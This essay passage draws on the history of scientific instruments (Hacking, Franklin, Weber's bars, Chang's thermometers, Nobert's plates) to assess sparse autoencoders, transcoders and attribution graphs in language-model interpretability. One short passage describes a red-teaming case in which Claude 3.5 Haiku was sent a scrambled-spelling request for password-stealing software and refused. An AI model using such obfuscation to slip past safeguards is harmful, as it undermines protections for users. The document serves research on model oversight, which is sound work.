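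Hacking's claim holds in part for a sparse dictionary. Someone can browse latents on Neuronpedia and learn with practice which kinds to distrust, without knowing how the dictionary was trained. But microscopists could learn to ignore false fringes because they looked at many objects whose edges they already knew. Dictionary users rarely have that kind of feedback, so they may learn only which latents look convincing.

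The two instruments also differ in what they produce. A ring in a micrograph is ring-shaped whichever theory is correct. A latent results from the training objective, in which the person running the training chose how much accuracy to give up for sparsity, and a different choice could have produced different directions. Someone who knows nothing about this objective can say when a latent is active, but can't say what the latent is.

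In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), Allan Franklin quotes Robert Ackermann's remark that an instrument that reads 2 will go on reading 2 after the theory changes, even if the reading then means something else. Similarly, if superposition turned out to be the wrong account of how models store information, a certain latent would still be active on text about Texas, but we would lose the reason for calling it one of the units that the model computes with.

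In his review of Hacking's book for the London Review of Books, Hilary Putnam accepted that experimenters can be confident in what they handle without a serious theory of it, but denied that the thing itself determines how they should describe it. A physicist can describe the same measurement as a measurement of electromagnetic fields or of forces acting at a distance. Even if Hacking is right that we have good reason to believe in whatever we can manipulate, successfully changing a latent would not show whether "Texas" is the right name for it.

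### Franklin's strategies

Franklin accepts two of Hacking's reasons for believing a result, which are that experimenters can intervene on the object and that different instruments agree. He then asks what to do when there is only one kind of instrument, or when nobody can intervene. He lists seven further strategies:

- Check that the apparatus reproduces something known. A new spectrometer should show the Balmer series, a familiar set of lines in the light from hydrogen.
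- Look for artefacts that ought to be there. Chemists who had to put a sample in an oil paste expected to find the spectrum of the oil on top of the sample's own.
- Rule out the other explanations. Scientists who reported electrical discharges in Saturn's rings argued that faulty telemetry, lightning, dust and effects of the planet's surroundings could not have produced the signal.
- Use the pattern in the results. A poor telescope might have shown Galileo spurious dots near Jupiter, but hardly dots that went into eclipse and obeyed Kepler's third law.
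- Compare the result with a well-supported theory of the phenomenon. Two experiments put the mass of the W boson, a subatomic particle, at about 81 and 80 GeV, and theory had predicted about 82.
- Use an apparatus whose own theory has good support, such as a radio telescope.
- Use statistics. In the 1960s particle physicists would usually announce a new particle when a bump on a graph stood three standard deviations above the background. Chance produces such a bump at a given point only 0.27% of the time, but physicists were plotting so many graphs that some false bumps were likely. They moved to four standard deviations, or 0.0064%.

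Franklin doesn't claim that any of these strategies guarantees a correct result, alone or in combination. Physicists use as many as they conveniently can. Interpretability researchers have fewer to choose from, because they have no well-supported theory of what a language model should contain. But the statistical warning applies directly to them, because a dictionary with 30 million latents gives its user many chances to find one that happens to fit a hypothesis.

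Checking an apparatus against known results also carries a risk, as a search for free quarks shows. The physicist Morpurgo was looking for particles with a third or two-thirds of the electron's charge. His apparatus at first gave charges of every size. After he moved two plates further apart, he got only whole multiples of the electron's charge, and he reported finding no fractional charges. The sociologist Andrew Pickering describes this as making the apparatus, the theory of the apparatus and the theory of charge support one another. Franklin replies that physicists since Robert Millikan had found that charge comes in whole units, so an apparatus that failed to show this was not working.

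Franklin is right about the first set-up. But the result that persuaded Morpurgo his apparatus was working was also one of the two possible answers to his question. An experimenter in that position can easily stop adjusting too soon. Einstein and the physicist Wander de Haas stopped looking for errors in a measurement of the electron's magnetic properties once they got the value of 1 that their theory predicted. Many others thought the measurement important enough to repeat, and they eventually agreed on a different value.

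### Weber's bars and the experimenter's regress

The best-known argument that such checks cannot settle a dispute comes from the search for gravitational waves, which general relativity predicts. Joseph Weber, at the University of Maryland, hung large aluminium bars in a vacuum. A passing wave should make a bar vibrate slightly, and crystals attached to the bar turned the vibration into an electrical signal. Weber compared two bars far apart, because a wave should shake both together. To estimate how often signals from the two bars would coincide by chance, he compared the records again with one shifted in time.

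In 1969 Joseph Weber claimed to be detecting about seven gravitational wave events a day (Feiten, *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*). This was about a thousand times the rate that physicists expected from general relativity (Franklin 2010, *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*). Six other experiments looked for the waves and did not find them.

The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed physicists involved in the dispute over Joseph Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves, and described what he calls the experimenter's regress. To find out whether detectable waves are reaching the Earth, we need a good detector, meaning one that gives the right result. But we don't know the right result until we know whether the waves are reaching the Earth. So when somebody fails to repeat Weber's finding, either there are no detectable waves or the new detector is bad. Weber found fault with all six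 of the negative experiments, and some of his critics found fault with five of them.

Collins also asked the physicists how they judged each other's work. Their answers included the size of the laboratory, the experimenter's personality and even nationality. He inferred that no set of scientific criteria could have settled the matter. Feiten objects that people can use unscientific reasons even when scientific ones exist. This objection seems correct, but the regress doesn't depend on the interviews, so it still needs an answer.

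Franklin argues that calibration can justify trusting an instrument. Weber's critics fed pulses of known energy into their own bar detectors and showed that they could detect the pulses. Weber couldn't detect such pulses, and neither could the critics when they used his method of analysis. So physicists could compare the detectors without first deciding whether there were any gravitational waves to find.

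Collins replies that calibration assumes the artificial pulse affects the bar as a real wave would. The critics applied an electrostatic pulse to one end, while a gravitational wave would act on the whole bar. Because of this difference, one researcher tried calibrating his detector with the gravity of a small rotating bar. In notes on his own work, Collins says that Weber could have rejected even that test, and could have defended his case for longer by refusing electrostatic calibration. Collins also says he never meant to claim that Weber's critics were irrational or that replication was impossible.

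Weber's excuses included claims that other people could test. He argued that real waves must produce longer pulses than his critics assumed, which his method of analysis was better at finding. The critics had already run his method on their own data and found nothing, and Ronald Drever's group had looked for longer pulses without success. Weber had also suggested that a wave might release energy stored in the bar, which would make his detectors more sensitive than anyone calculated. Drever's group spent two months injecting pulses slightly too weak to detect, and none became detectable. The regress has no logical end, because Weber could always have found another excuse, but each of these results made his position harder to defend.

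People could assess the most damaging evidence against Weber's results without holding any view about gravitational waves. *Detection of gravity waves challenged*, Richard Garwin's December 1974 letter in Physics Today, described an error in one of Weber's programs. The program could count events at the very beginning or end of a stretch of data as coincidences when they were not. This error had produced nearly all the supposedly real coincidences on one four-day tape. Weber's group had also reported an excess of coincidences with a detector in Rochester, but the matching events were four hours apart because one clock was on Eastern Daylight Time and the other on Greenwich Mean Time.

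Garwin's colleague James Levine then showed how someone could get a positive result from random numbers. He divided two streams of them into 40 segments. For each segment, he tried three thresholds in each stream and kept whichever of the nine combinations gave the most coincidences. Together, the segments showed an excess of six standard deviations.

Weber replied that his group had corrected the programming error, that two other laboratories had made larger mistakes with the same tape, and that the corrected rate of eight events a day agreed with what he had published. He denied that his conclusions depended on one series of tapes. That may be a fair defence against the charge about the program, but it doesn't answer the general worry about thresholds. Weber did say he had dealt with the selection of data in a conference paper. In 1976, after most physicists had stopped paying attention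 to his claims, he published results for a range of thresholds.

I think these mistakes are the best reply to Collins, better than calibration. Anyone could recognise a wrong clock or a faulty program without knowing the right result, so the regress doesn't apply. Physicists have since detected gravitational waves with LIGO, a far more sensitive observatory whose teams also practised on planted signals. Weber was right that the waves exist, but their existence is not evidence that his bars detected them.

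### Thermometers without a standard

Weber's critics knew how much energy they were putting into their bars, but the first people to build thermometers had no known temperatures to test them with. Hasok Chang, a philosopher and historian of science, describes this problem in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). To find out whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, you have to measure its temperature, which requires a thermometer you already trust.

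In Chang's account, people overcame this problem gradually. They started with touch, then built devices in which a fluid rose when things felt hotter. These mostly agreed with touch but were more consistent. Lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one, while the fluid stays at the same height. So people came to trust the device over their hands in such cases, even though they had first trusted it because it agreed with their hands. They used these devices to look for events that always happen at the same temperature, such as water boiling, and marked scales accordingly. Better instruments then showed that the boiling point varies with conditions, and people corrected for that too. They never had a standard they had proved correct at any stage of this process, which Chang calls epistemic iteration.

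In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without knowing the true temperature, which was to check whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed more closely. Thermometers that agree can all be wrong, so this test can only rule out bad types.

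Chang's history shows that a field can make progress without a standard, but thermometry had a good starting point in touch, which is unreliable but does respond to temperature. The nearest thing interpretability researchers have is a reader's sense of what a set of passages has in common, and the model may be responding to something else in them.

### Asking the same of a sparse dictionary

The regress also applies to dictionaries. A good dictionary is one whose latents match the model's features, but nobody has an independent list of those features, and training a dictionary is one of the main ways of trying to produce one. If two dictionaries divide the activations differently, researchers can't look up which is right. Labels that make sense are better evidence than a good fit. But researchers who adjust the training only until the labels make sense are repeating the mistake of Einstein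 and de Haas, who stopped when they got the result they expected.

Researchers can still test a dictionary without a list of the model's actual features. They can try it on a small model whose contents they know, which is the equivalent of Hacking's grid, and then ask how closely a language model resembles the small one. They can also plant a feature in a larger model and see whether the dictionary finds it, though Collins would ask whether a planted feature behaves like one the model learned by itself. A dictionary that misses the planted feature has a definite fault, and if it finds the feature, the researchers learn something about features of that kind.

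Levine's test is easy to copy. Researchers can run their whole procedure, including the labelling, on data that contains nothing to find, and count the convincing results. It also helps to choose thresholds before looking at the results and to report how many attempts failed. Garwin complained that Weber's group published data with an excess of coincidences and left out data without one. Lindsey and colleagues did better by disclosing their low success rate, which lets readers at least allow for the selection when judging the Dallas graph.

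## Finding out what the tool does to the model it examines

You can often tell from an instrument's design what it cannot show, before anyone tests it. In 1873, Ernst Abbe published a theory of how evenly spaced lines form an image, which gave such a limit for the light microscope. Light passing through the lines splits into several beams. One goes straight on, and the others bend to each side, at wider angles when the lines are closer together. The lens forms an image of the lines by bringing at least two of these beams back together. If the lines are so close that every bent beam misses the lens, only the straight beam gets through, and the image is evenly bright, with no lines.

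The smallest spacing that a microscope can show is about λ/(2NA), where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA is the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens accepts. The 2 comes from tilting the illumination, so that light passing straight through the specimen enters at one edge of the lens and light bent by the specimen enters at the opposite edge. For green light of 550 nanometres and an excellent lens with a numerical aperture of 1.4, the limit is 550/2.8 nanometres, or about 0.2 micrometres. A bacterium one micrometre across is visible, but lines 0.1 micrometres apart merge into a grey patch at any magnification.

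Abbe also showed that a microscope can produce detail the specimen lacks. When he blocked the first bent beam on each side and let the second through, the image had twice as many lines as the specimen.

Someone who knows a microscope's resolution limit will not take a blank image as proof that nothing was there. Knowing which assumption the limit comes from can also help people get past it. Some modern microscopes resolve details well below 0.2 micrometres by making fluorescent molecules light up a few at a time and locating each one separately. Nobody has a formula like Abbe's for the features that a sparse dictionary will miss, but the dictionary's assumptions are visible in its equations.

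### What a sparse dictionary assumes

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe the usual kind of dictionary with two equations and a loss, which is the quantity that training makes as small as possible. Let *x* be the list of the model's activations at one place in the network, for one token. An encoder turns *x* into a much longer list *f*, which gives the activity of every latent. A decoder then tries to rebuild *x* from *f*:

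f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

*E* and *D* are tables of learned numbers, *b* and *c* are learned constants, and σ sets most of the activities to zero. Each column of *D* is one latent's direction. The first part of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second part, *S*, is a penalty that grows as more latents become active, and whoever runs the training sets its weight, λ. Some versions add a term to revive latents that have stopped responding to anything.

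The decoder can only add directions together, so the dictionary describes everything in the model as a sum of directions. Leask and colleagues mention earlier work on a dictionary for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in which several latents together form a circle representing the days of the week. The dictionary lists these latents separately, so a user who looks them up one at a time will not discover the circle.

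The sparsity penalty builds in the assumption that the model uses few features at once. If the model uses hundreds of weak ones, training will favour a dictionary that drops or merges them. One common version of the penalty adds up the latents' activities, which makes the dictionary understate how active even the correct latents are. Another version, TopK, keeps only the *k* most active latents for each token, so a full stop gets the same number of latents as the most complicated word.

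A penalty that adds up the activities of latents can produce compounds. Suppose two latents stand for different properties, their directions are at right angles and of length 1, and both are active at strength 1. The penalty is then 2. A single latent of length 1 pointing midway between them can rebuild the same activations at strength √2, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41. If the two properties often occur together, the penalty therefore favors giving the combination its own latent, even if the model represents the properties separately.

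The number of latents is also fixed before training starts. It is the tool's most visible setting, and people often talk about it as if it were magnification.

### Whether a larger dictionary is a stronger lens

The comparison with magnification fits one well-known effect. When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, a latent from the smaller one often splits into several. Leask and colleagues cite a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, which became three latents in a larger dictionary, one each for letters, digits and encoded plain text. The larger dictionary seems to show the parts of something that had appeared whole, as a stronger lens would.

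To find out whether splitting is all that happens, Leask and colleagues trained eight dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. They moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, a method they call stitching. A latent that improves the reconstruction adds information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that makes it worse duplicates something already there. Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted most latents by how closely their directions matched any direction in the smaller dictionary.

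In the dictionary with 1,536 latents, 657 were new, with no close match in the dictionary with 768. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller dictionary's reconstructions are noticeably worse on text where that latent is active. This means the smaller dictionary was missing something, rather than representing it coarsely.

Larger dictionaries also contain compound latents. Leask and colleagues trained a second dictionary on the directions of a first one to see whether the first one's latents would break down into simpler parts. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of smaller dictionaries.

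This evidence is good but incomplete. The second dictionary accounts for only about 55% of the variation in the directions, so the Einstein latent may also contain something specific to Einstein. Both dictionaries are sparse and rely on the same assumptions, so the second could have broken up a genuine unit rather than revealed a false one built by the first.

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and impossible to divide further. They conclude that no single dictionary size will give such a set, because enlarging a dictionary supplies missing latents but also produces more compound ones. They studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries, and they remain unsure whether canonical units exist. They advise trying several sizes and using whichever suits the task.

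Dictionary size is a poor match for magnification. A microscopist who changes lenses still looks at the same spot and can see how the new details fit inside the old outline. Someone who changes dictionaries gets a new classification, in which some old categories have split, some have combined and new ones have appeared. Size also affects what a reader would count. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a latent active on all of them. They found none, and the latents became less general as the dictionary grew. This is one reason they group latents by hand before drawing a diagram.

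The number of latents allowed to be active at once may matter more for reliability than the size of the dictionary. The two are often increased together, but Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, varied them separately in TopK dictionaries for GPT-2. They measured how often a latent that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase of it. For rare latents, this fell from 65% to 50% as the number allowed per token rose from 32 to 128, while quadrupling the dictionary size made almost no difference. Reconstruction improved as more latents were allowed, so a user who chose the setting with the best reconstruction would have got the least stable rare latents.

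Huang and colleagues trace the losses to latents that are only just strong enough to be among the *k* kept active, so a small change in wording can push them out. A latent may also drop out correctly, because it represents the wording rather than the meaning, but that would not explain why so many more drop out when only *k* has changed. Anyone relying on a rare latent should therefore know how many latents could be active at once, as well as how many the dictionary has.

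### From a transcoder to a graph

A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct the activations at one place in the model, so it describes those activations but not how the model computed them. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) presents an alternative for studying the computation, the transcoder, which learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input.

The cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues use does this for all the MLP layers together. Each layer of a language model reads from a running total of activations, called the residual stream, and adds its own output to it. If *x*ₖ is the residual stream at layer *k*, the activities of that layer's latents are

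aₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖxₖ)

where JumpReLU sets to zero any value below a learned threshold. A latent at one layer can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. The predicted output of the MLP at layer *k* is therefore a sum over all the layers so far:

ŷₖ = D(1→k)a₁ + D(2→k)a₂ + … + D(k→k)aₖ

Training again minimises the squared error plus a penalty on activity. Ameisen and colleagues calculate the penalty by joining the directions a latent writes across all layers into one vector, then multiplying that vector's length by the latent's activity. They then apply a function that limits how large the penalty can get.

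The replacement model runs on these predicted outputs, with its attention layers working as usual. A small error at an early layer changes the inputs to later layers, and because the transcoder was not trained on such altered inputs, errors can build up.

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues make a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record how much weight each attention head (a separate unit of an attention layer) gives each token, along with the factors by which the model rescales its activations. They hold these values fixed in the replacement model. At every layer and token, they also add an error node containing whatever the latents did not reconstruct.

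The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original model, but this match is not evidence that the latents are good. A transcoder with random directions would also produce an exact match, because the error nodes would supply nearly all of the MLP output that the transcoder is meant to reconstruct.

Holding attention and rescaling fixed has a useful consequence. What each latent receives, before its threshold applies, is now a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. Each contribution is an edge in the graph. The edge from a source latent *s* to a target *t* is

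A(s→t) = a(s) × Σₖ d(s,k)ᵀ J(k→t) e(t)

Here *a*(*s*) is the activity of the source, *d*(*s*,*k*) is the direction it writes at layer *k*, and *e*(*t*) is the direction the target reads. *J* describes how the fixed attention and the residual stream carry the signal from source to target. The sum runs from the source's layer to the layer just before the target's. A source has a large effect if it is very active and what it writes, once it reaches the target, lines up with what the target reads. Edges from tokens and error nodes have the same form, without the activity factor. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a path traced backward ends when it reaches one.

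### A graph small enough to compute by hand

Suppose a graph has three nodes leading to the output "Austin": the token "Dallas", an error node, and a latent for Texas. The numbers here are invented. The token contributes 3 to the Texas latent and the error node contributes 1. If the total of 4 is above the latent's threshold, the latent's activity is 4. Each unit of this activity adds 0.5 to the score for "Austin", and the token adds 0.5 directly.

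| From | To | Edge | Share of the target's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" token | Texas latent | 3 | 0.75 |
| Error node | Texas latent | 1 | 0.25 |
| Texas latent | "Austin" | 4 × 0.5 = 2 | 0.80 |
| "Dallas" token | "Austin" | 0.5 | 0.20 |

A node's influence on the output is the sum of the contributions from its paths, and each path's contribution is the product of the shares along it. The token's direct path contributes 0.20 and its path through Texas contributes 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60, for a total of 0.80. The error node's only path contributes 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20. So a fifth of the influence on the answer starts from an error node, which has no interpretation, even though no error node connects directly to the output.

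Real graphs have too many paths to list. Ameisen and colleagues put the shares in a matrix *A* and calculate A + A² + A³ + …, where each power covers paths one step longer than the last. The sum equals (I − A)⁻¹ − I, which a computer can find with one matrix inversion. They use the absolute value of each edge, so influence measures how much a node is involved in producing the answer, whether it supports the answer or opposes it.

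The same shares determine which nodes the program keeps when it prunes the graph. With the usual settings, it keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. Ameisen and colleagues chose these thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary. In one of their graphs, for an acronym, the usual setting leaves 55 nodes, while keeping 95% of the influence would leave 236.

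### What the accuracy figures measure

The most direct test of a replacement model is whether, without error nodes, it does what the original does. For an 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders of several sizes, the largest with 10 million latents. The replacement model built from the largest had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The researchers drew these prompts at random from ordinary text, but kept only those where the original predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence. This removed many easy cases, so the rate for text in general could well be higher.

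Such figures are hard to compare because they depend on the choice of prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement between a model with 0.6 billion parameters and its replacement, but on prompts written for that study. The gap between this and the earlier figure therefore doesn't show that the newer transcoders are twice as good.

Normalised error is the difference between the predicted and real MLP outputs, relative to the size of the real outputs and averaged over the layers. It was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, even though Haiku's transcoder had 30 million latents and used an average of 235 per token, compared with 88 for the 18-layer model's. The best-known graphs, including the one for Dallas, come from Haiku, so they depend on the less accurate transcoder.

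An error of 11.5% can look small beside a failure to match half the prompts because the test for each layer uses correct inputs, while in a replacement model each layer also receives the errors of earlier layers. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies transcoders to an image generator, likewise notes that small errors can compound over 16 layers and four rounds of processing until the picture changes substantially, so good figures for single layers do not show that the whole replacement works.

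Two more scores, completeness and replacement, describe the graph of a single prompt. The definitions here follow *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026). Completeness is the fraction of each node's input that comes from latents or tokens instead of error nodes, averaged across nodes with more weight on the influential ones. Replacement is the fraction of influence that travels from the tokens to the output without passing through an error node.

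In the Dallas example, the replacement score is 0.80. To calculate the completeness score, the output gets all its input from interpretable nodes and has a weight of 1, while the Texas latent gets 75% of its input from them and has a weight of 0.80. The weighted average is (1 + 0.75 × 0.80)/(1 + 0.80), or 0.89. Completeness is the more lenient score because a path with one bad step still gets credit for its other steps.

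Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 for one example graph from the 18-layer model, whose prompt the model completes with "telephone". These figures may not be typical, though they are often the ones people remember. In this graph, about two-fifths of the influence reaches the output through an error node. Both scores describe the graph before pruning. If the removed nodes are counted as unexplained, as Ameisen and colleagues do when choosing a threshold, completeness in the 55-node acronym graph is only 0.70.

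With transcoders that write to one layer each, completeness on the "telephone" prompt was nearly the same as with cross-layer transcoders, at 0.78, but replacement dropped to 0.37. Longer paths are a likely reason. If 80% of the input at every step is interpretable, 64% of the influence gets through two steps without meeting an error, but only 41% gets through four. Cross-layer latents shorten the paths, so they would raise the replacement score even if the model really does take four steps.

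### What the graph leaves out

The most serious gap is attention. An attention head at one token scores each earlier token and brings over information mainly from those with high scores. Because Ameisen and colleagues hold these scores fixed, their graph shows what information moved but not why those tokens scored highly. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph correctly attributes this to the earlier "Sally". It leaves out the more interesting part, which is why the model selected that word. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but doesn't show how the model identified B as the correct answer.

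*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) fills much of this gap by splitting attention scores into contributions from pairs of latents. An attention score comes from multiplying a query at the current token with a key at the earlier token. If the query and key are each a sum of latents, their product is a sum over pairs. Two latents in the query and three in the key give six terms, and the largest terms show why the score was high. Kamath and colleagues also calculate which heads carry each edge, so a reader can tell which scores matter.

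For "Aunt Sally", Kamath and colleagues found heads that attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. In the multiple-choice case, the heads attend more to tokens where a latent for "correct answer" is active. For a question about whether bananas are yellow, they found one set of heads that responds when the colour and the fruit go together and another that responds when they don't. Intervening on these heads could reverse the model's answer. They had expected the model to work out a banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear evidence of this.

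For this improvement, Kamath and colleagues replaced transcoders with a sparse autoencoder at every layer, because the number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the distance between two layers. The drawback is that edges passing through an MLP are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied. The method also explains attention scores but not the competition between them. A head may attend to one token because another scored low, and users still have to search for such cases by hand.

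Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) take a different approach to attention in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. They divide the space in which queries and keys meet into a few interpretable parts, and find that attention scores are high when query and key features line up within those parts. Graphs from early 2025, however, leave out attention.

Error nodes are a different kind of gap, because the graph at least shows where they are. They can still hide everything that matters. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for password-stealing software in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they could not trace what had set off the refusal. The transcoder's training data probably included little text like it. This is discouraging because people checking a model's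 safety will often be interested in strange prompts. Even in the multiple-choice case, error nodes hid part of how the model worked out which answer was correct.

Graphs also leave out inactive latents. Haiku has latents that promote refusing to answer, and latents for familiar people suppress them. If the model wrongly treats an unknown name as familiar, the refusal latents stay inactive, and an ordinary graph omits them even though their inactivity is what matters. Ameisen and colleagues found the refusal latents by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". This method works well, but the user has to suspect something before making the comparison.

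### Steps that cross-layer latents skip

A careful reader can allow for missing attention and error nodes, but it is harder to allow for a graph that looks complete and shows fewer steps than the model takes. Ameisen and colleagues found a possible case themselves, using the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With single-layer transcoders, the graph had a path of seven successive latents for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed them into latents at the first layer. If the model is only repeating the same step, the shorter graph is much easier to read. But the longer graph also showed latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other in turn, which the shorter graph did not show.

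*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) argues that the training encourages such omissions. The work began as a one-week project and is described in a LessWrong post. The researchers built a tiny network by hand that takes four inputs and determines whether the first two differ and the last two also differ. The first layer compares the members of each pair, and the second layer combines the results. The network can't answer without the unit in the second layer.

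A cross-layer transcoder trained on this network reproduced every output perfectly without using any latents in the second layer. Eight latents in the first layer acted as a lookup table that mapped the inputs directly to the final answer. Single-layer transcoders, which cannot write to later layers, kept the two steps.

This preference comes from the penalty, which is lower for one latent that writes to several layers than for separate latents doing the same work. If a latent writes a direction of length 1 to each of four layers, the four directions joined into one list have a length of √4, or 2, so the penalty is about half what it would be for four separate latents. Once a latent is active at an early layer, using it to write to later ones adds little to the penalty.

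The transcoder could easily act as a lookup table for the toy network, because it had 32 latents per layer and the network has only 16 possible inputs. No lookup table could cover every input a language model might receive. But the result shows that reconstruction can be perfect even when a step is missing, so perfect reconstruction doesn't prove that a graph has the right steps.

The evidence from language models is less direct. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while single-layer transcoders trained the same way did not have this imbalance. In Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, nearly all the influence in the cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers, while with single-layer transcoders the influence built up evenly. Both results match the theory's predictions, but a cross-layer transcoder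 that correctly merged repeated features would also move activity towards the early layers.

Gemma reliably continues the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", from a standard software licence, with "sell". The single-layer graph contains latents for lists of present-tense verbs. These latents are also active on other text, including a licence the researchers made up, which suggests that the model uses its general knowledge of grammar, with some memorised corrections. The researchers found no counterpart to these latents in the cross-layer graph, where the continuation looks like pure memorisation. The two graphs would therefore lead to different predictions about how Gemma would handle an unfamiliar licence.

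The researchers admit that the cross-layer graph could be correct here, and that some steps shown by the other tool could be artefacts. But changing the verb latents changed the verb form Gemma produced in both licences, which is some reason to think the model uses them. The researchers propose applying the penalty in full to each layer a latent writes to. One reader of the post had already tried something similar on another model, and the imbalance between layers hardly changed. For now, the easiest precaution is to count the active latents at each layer. If a layer has almost none, but disabling its neurons changes the model's answer, the graph is missing something the model does.

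## Testing the tool on models whose contents are known

In 1827 the physician C. R. Goring examined a scale from a butterfly's wing seven times, uncovering a little more of his lens each time. The ridges running along the scale appeared early, but the much finer markings across it appeared only when the lens was fully open. Walker, in *Exploring classic insect test objects for the optical microscope*, counts this series as important for optics because it showed, almost fifty years before Abbe explained why, that a wide opening reveals fine detail. The scale stayed the same, so any difference in the image came from the lens.

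Microscopists used insect scales and diatoms to compare lenses and to train beginners. Goring and the optician Andrew Pritchard took the name "test objects" for these specimens from astronomy, according to *Test Objects in Victorian Microscopy*, a 2026 conference paper.

Insect scales make poor standards because they vary and nobody knows in advance what is on them. Walker and a fellow collector found that early slides labelled *menelaus* hold scales unlike those of the butterfly that now has that name. The silverfish scale, which an 1835 handbook pictured as a test object, has a worse fault. Under a good lens it shows an intricate pattern of beads and cross-lines, but according to a collector's page, *Scale of Lepisma saccharina*, electron microscopes later revealed that this pattern is an artefact, probably caused by the way the scale bends light. Anyone who chose a lens because it showed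 the beads most clearly was therefore judging it by how well it displayed an artefact.

### Nobert's lines and Woodward's count

The German instrument maker Friedrich Nobert thought nature could not supply a standard for testing microscopes, so he made one. He attached a diamond point to his machine for dividing circles and ruled bands of parallel lines on glass, each band finer than the last. Florida State University's *Friedrich Adolf Nobert (1806-1881)* gives the spacings on his first plate, from 1845, as 1/1000 to 1/4000 of a Paris line, an old French unit of about 2.26 millimetres. He had made seven designs by 1873 and included a plate with every microscope he sold.

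The finest lines on Nobert's nineteen-band test plate were about 0.23 micrometres apart. A Boston microscopist reported that he and a colleague had seen them "satisfactorily", though he thought it impossible to count them. *Remarks on the nineteen-band Test-plate of Nobert* (Woodward, 1868) explains why Woodward, an American army surgeon, didn't believe this. He had seen lines in the nineteenth band himself, and his colleague Edward Curtis had photographed them. When Woodward counted the lines, he was satisfied with those in the first fifteen bands. But the clear lines in photographs of the seventeenth were not the ones Nobert had ruled, because one photograph showed 30 lines and another showed 40, while Nobert said he had ruled 51.

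At first, a wrong count had not convinced anyone that the lines were false. When an earlier photograph showed too few lines in the sixteenth and seventeenth bands, Woodward and Curtis supposed that part of each band was out of focus, and Nobert supposed that Curtis had photographed the wrong bands. It helped that Woodward and Curtis could produce false lines in a band they could resolve. Two slightly imperfect photographs of the thirteenth band showed 25 lines and 16 lines, while a good one showed all 40. Woodward could therefore compare false lines with real ones from the same band, and the false ones looked much like the lines in the bands he doubted.

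An instrument at its limit may produce an obvious blur or false detail that looks real. Woodward could tell real detail from false because the correct number of lines was known from the settings of Nobert's ruling machine, independently of any microscope. The finest lines on Nobert's last plate were about 0.11 micrometres apart, closer than Abbe's theory allows an ordinary light microscope to show, so anyone who reported seeing them with one was certainly mistaken.

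### Activations with known ingredients

The closest thing to Nobert's plate for a sparse dictionary is a set of artificial activations. A researcher picks a list of directions to serve as the features, switches on a few at a time, adds them together, and trains the dictionary on the sums. The researcher knows the features exactly, but the test involves no language model, text or computation.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at once. They tested TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries. BatchTopK, a variant of TopK, fixes only the average number of active latents over a batch, so some activations can use more than others. In a Matryoshka dictionary, the first few latents must give a reasonable reconstruction alone, then a larger group must, and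 so on. Each dictionary had the right number of latents, 3,200, and aimed for the right number active, 20. These conditions were generous, because nobody working on a real language model knows either number.

Korznikov and colleagues compared each feature with the latent closest to it in direction, looking for a cosine above 0.8 (1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles). When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three reached an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered almost no features. BatchTopK found three out of 3,200.

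In a real model, some features are probably far more common than others, so in the second experiment the most common features were active on about one activation in 16 and the rarest on about one in 300,000. All four types now had an explained variance of about 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

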